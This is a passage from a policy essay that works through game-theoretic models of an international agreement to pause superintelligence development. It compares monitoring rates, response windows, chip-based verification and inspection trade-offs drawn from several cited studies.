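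Monitoring uncovers a breakout at a random moment. Let *m* be the average number of findings per month about a country that is cheating, and *w* the response window in months. If a finding arrives within the window, the other country restarts development and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If none arrives in time, which happens with probability e^(−*mw*), the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is best when

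3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires e^(−*mw*) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and *mw* to be at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take an average of 31 months to discover a breakout.

The countries must also be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, and either can refuse the agreement and race instead. Both join only if

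2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0,

so *m* can be at most 0.056. Any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 therefore supports a pause. The lowest costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, which is still better than a race.

At this lowest rate, the chance of timely detection is 32 percent. That is enough to deter cheating because a country caught in time loses 2.2, and 32 percent of 2.2 is 0.7, the amount a successful breakout would add to the payoff from cooperation. Neither country gains by cheating, so the violation rate is zero in this equilibrium. But if a government miscalculated and tried a breakout, it would succeed 68 percent of the time.

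### Why the agreement has a clock

In the model, compute doubles every six months even during the pause. A country that breaks out later starts from the same level of capability but with more chips, so it catches up with the leader sooner. This leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
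|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two limits on *m* meet at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries will pay for twice as many findings, and a window of 3.4 months is enough. The pause then holds until month 31.8, when only 4.2 months of the planned 36 remain. The scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries will pay for at most 0.028 findings a month, which is too few even at the start, so no agreement is possible.

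Slow decisions also shorten the time the pause can last. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. A government that spends a few weeks debating whether its evidence is good enough could therefore shorten the agreement by several months.

Gan suggests lengthening the pause by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research and verifying compliance. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5. Limiting the growth of compute would address the cause more directly. If compute doubled every three months, the pause would hold only until month 10.9, so slower growth should help considerably.

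### Closely matched rivals

If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would let this agreement start.

Between two countries of equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once. If being ahead is enough to win, the response window is zero and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. A pause is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a cheat needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it can't start at all if six months' progress is enough.

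The real gap may already be too small for the agreement to hold at the model's standard monitoring cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The model requires 6.9 months at that cost, so the agreement would need cheaper monitoring from the start.

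### What the dates depend on

These dates depend on the model's inputs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Raising the value of control from 4 to 6 would move the last date from month 18.9 to about month 12. If the leader expected to win 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the last date would move up to month 2.9. The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any particular month, because it follows from the growth of compute.

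The countries also pay for monitoring in advance, so they are committed to inspecting, as the railway was not. A real agreement would need to protect the monitoring budget from annual cuts.

The model assumes that every finding is true. If each month instead brought a 1 percent chance of a false alarm that ended the pause, the chance of at least one in 36 months would be 30 percent, which would lower the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.04. Breakout would be more tempting, and the countries would have less reason to pay for monitoring. Deterrence would require at least 0.05 findings a month from the start, but the countries would pay for fewer than 0.04. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a month, the pause could still last until about month 15. The countries could investigate each alarm before reacting, but that would use up part of the response window.

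It's also unclear whether overtaking the leader would be decisive. In the model's simulation of AI progress, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the frozen leader. But if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to coerce the leader before the restart.

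The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the simulation, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 40 percent in the payoffs. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Detection would then have no consequences, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. The countries would have to get through the first six months without a working deterrent.

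Governments gain less from cooperating if a race is much less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe from developing AI at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the pause can be supported only until month 0.1 at the standard monitoring cost. So this kind of deterrence works best when governments think a race is dangerous enough that they want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that a threat to start one isn't credible.

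### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the assumption that a successful breakout is better than mutual restraint. People who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) usually argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that if this is true, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of the AI would be disastrous. They add that even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

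A country that understood these dangers would face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country it leaves behind gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts its text.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back, so verification "does not need to be perfect."

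The two models differ mainly in how dangerous a lone breakout is. In Gan's model, raising the chance of catastrophe after a lone breakout from 20 percent to more than 34 percent would make breakout worth less than cooperation if the other numbers stayed the same, so nobody would want to cheat on a complying rival. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. On that risk alone, breakout would still be tempting. Katzke and Futerman's case depends on adding the risks of war and dictatorship, and on leaders taking all three seriously.

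Trust is still a problem even if they're right about the payoffs. They describe a US government that sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers a disaster and a Chinese superintelligence equally bad, it will go ahead. Verification that brought the 20 percent below 10 would change its mind. Reducing the estimate that far is much easier than proving that China has no secret project, but harder than the one-in-nine example suggests.

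Monitoring produces a similar trust dilemma in Gan's model. Once the chance of timely detection is above 32 percent, a country does best to comply if it expects the other to comply. But if it expects the other to race, pausing yields a payoff of 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it doesn't, while racing yields 1.0 either way. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed the agreement and paid for the monitoring. Katzke and Futerman's best answer is that verification might be needed mainly at the beginning, because trust would grow as the countries saw each other comply.

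### Guarantees built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie argue that devices sealed in with AI chips could make an agreement stable by detecting violations quickly. In their model, the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that defects first and then wins with probability *P* gets

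1.5 × 0.9 × *P*,

which is less than 1 as long as *P* is below 74 percent. If the chips reveal a violation almost at once, the other side can respond before the defector has built much of a lead, so *P* should stay close to 50 percent.

This conclusion depends on how much a country values winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough to tempt a country to defect. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the original threshold of 74 percent falls to 61 percent. A country that is already well ahead may not want to join the pause. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it would expect 1.08 from a race, so the other side would have to offer it a concession.

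Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported forbidden work than if they blocked it. If chips blocked it, a country that secretly found a way to unlock its own could pull ahead while its rival's stayed locked, whereas a rival whose chips only reported it could respond immediately. But an agreement based on reporting could collapse very suddenly, because both sides would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use. Blocking would be better if a violation could succeed within hours, before anyone could react to a report, but Aarne and Petrie don't consider this plausible at present.

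Good hardware could also make monitoring much cheaper. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. They report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. If detection is this cheap, the countries could afford far more than one finding every 31 months.

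But the relevant *m* is the detection rate at the best hidden site, however quickly the declared chips report. A government might also claim that some chips had been lost or destroyed. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing chips to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, so that the authorities could switch off any that went missing. This wouldn't affect older chips that lack this feature.

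Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. This is reassuring only while the open projects are advancing, because during a pause the covert project would just have to get beyond the point where they stopped.

### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see a different main obstacle to monitoring. Inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can often see other things too, such as where its defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman consider the monetary cost of monitoring usually negligible compared with the cost of arms and war.

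In their model, an agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing except violations, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would respond to cheating as quickly as it would without an agreement, so agreeing couldn't leave it worse off.

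Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how the two requirements can conflict. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, which US officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections could have prevented the 2003 war if they hadn't threatened Saddam's survival.

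Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where verification would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because inspectors would discover how little military equipment it had, and France might then stop relying on British protection.

Negotiators can sometimes design a check that reveals less. In the early 1980s, the United States asked to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether each missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

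Gan's model leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a country's security. At the start of the pause, each country is only 0.64 better off than in a race, after paying for the minimum monitoring needed to deter violations. If inspections exposed secrets worth more than that to either country, that country would refuse to join. Exposed secrets could also do more harm than an ordinary expense of the same size, because a rival may gain what the country loses.

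In an AI inspection, records of what chips have been doing may reveal a company's methods or a military project, and a list of data centres could help an attacker choose targets. Better technology won't necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring may also improve espionage, making agreements harder to reach.

Katzke and Futerman think the conflict would be mild for an agreement that covered only superintelligence. Training it would require enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and countries could keep their military AI on separate computers. They expect an agreement on AI in general to fail, because civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. The narrower agreement would work only while training superintelligence requires huge, distinctive sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)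 notes that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. If thousands of consumer devices could train a model together, checks on specialised AI chips would miss the training.

### When one violation is too many

If a single breakout could be catastrophic, a 68 percent chance that an attempt will succeed is hard to accept. Deterrence works on governments that calculate correctly and control everyone under them. An AI company or a security service might start a project that its head of state would have forbidden, much as some Chinese factories made CFC-11 despite the ban.

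A stricter standard than deterrence would limit the chance that an attempted breakout succeeds. Keeping that chance below 10 percent at the start of Gan's pause would take 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. This would cost each country 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. If each country spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, an attempted breakout would still succeed 51 percent of the time. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent for the countries to meet the 10 percent standard without spending more than 1.5 each.

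A weak agreement may still be safer than none. If the countries adopt the cheapest monitoring that deters and one of them tries a breakout anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the breakout succeeds and 40 percent if it leads to a race. The average is about 26 percent, compared with 40 percent if the countries race from the beginning. Someone who accepts these numbers and mainly fears human extinction should therefore prefer even an agreement that is certain to fail. But the country that kept such an agreement would do much worse than in a race, so a government that mainly fears defeat should not prefer it.

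Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable and propose much tighter limits. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. They would respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those fail, by disrupting the forbidden project, because restarting the race would be a poor response if any superintelligence could kill everyone. Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of such a conflict would stop anyone from starting one.

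Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a country could train it without any monitoring. Inspectors could interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Restrictions on research would still be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, and one breakthrough could make the chip limit ineffective even after years of accurate counts.

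Some would object that even this plan leaves too many chips in existence, so a country that abandoned it might build superintelligence before others could intervene. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI. They trust strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to prevent a breakout.

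The longer window would make monitoring far more effective, though. With ten years to respond instead of one, 0.038 findings a month would hold a breakout's chance of success to 1 percent. In Gan's model, that would reduce each country's payoff by about 1.04, which is less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The countries would also have to give up most of what they now use AI for, and the model doesn't include that loss.
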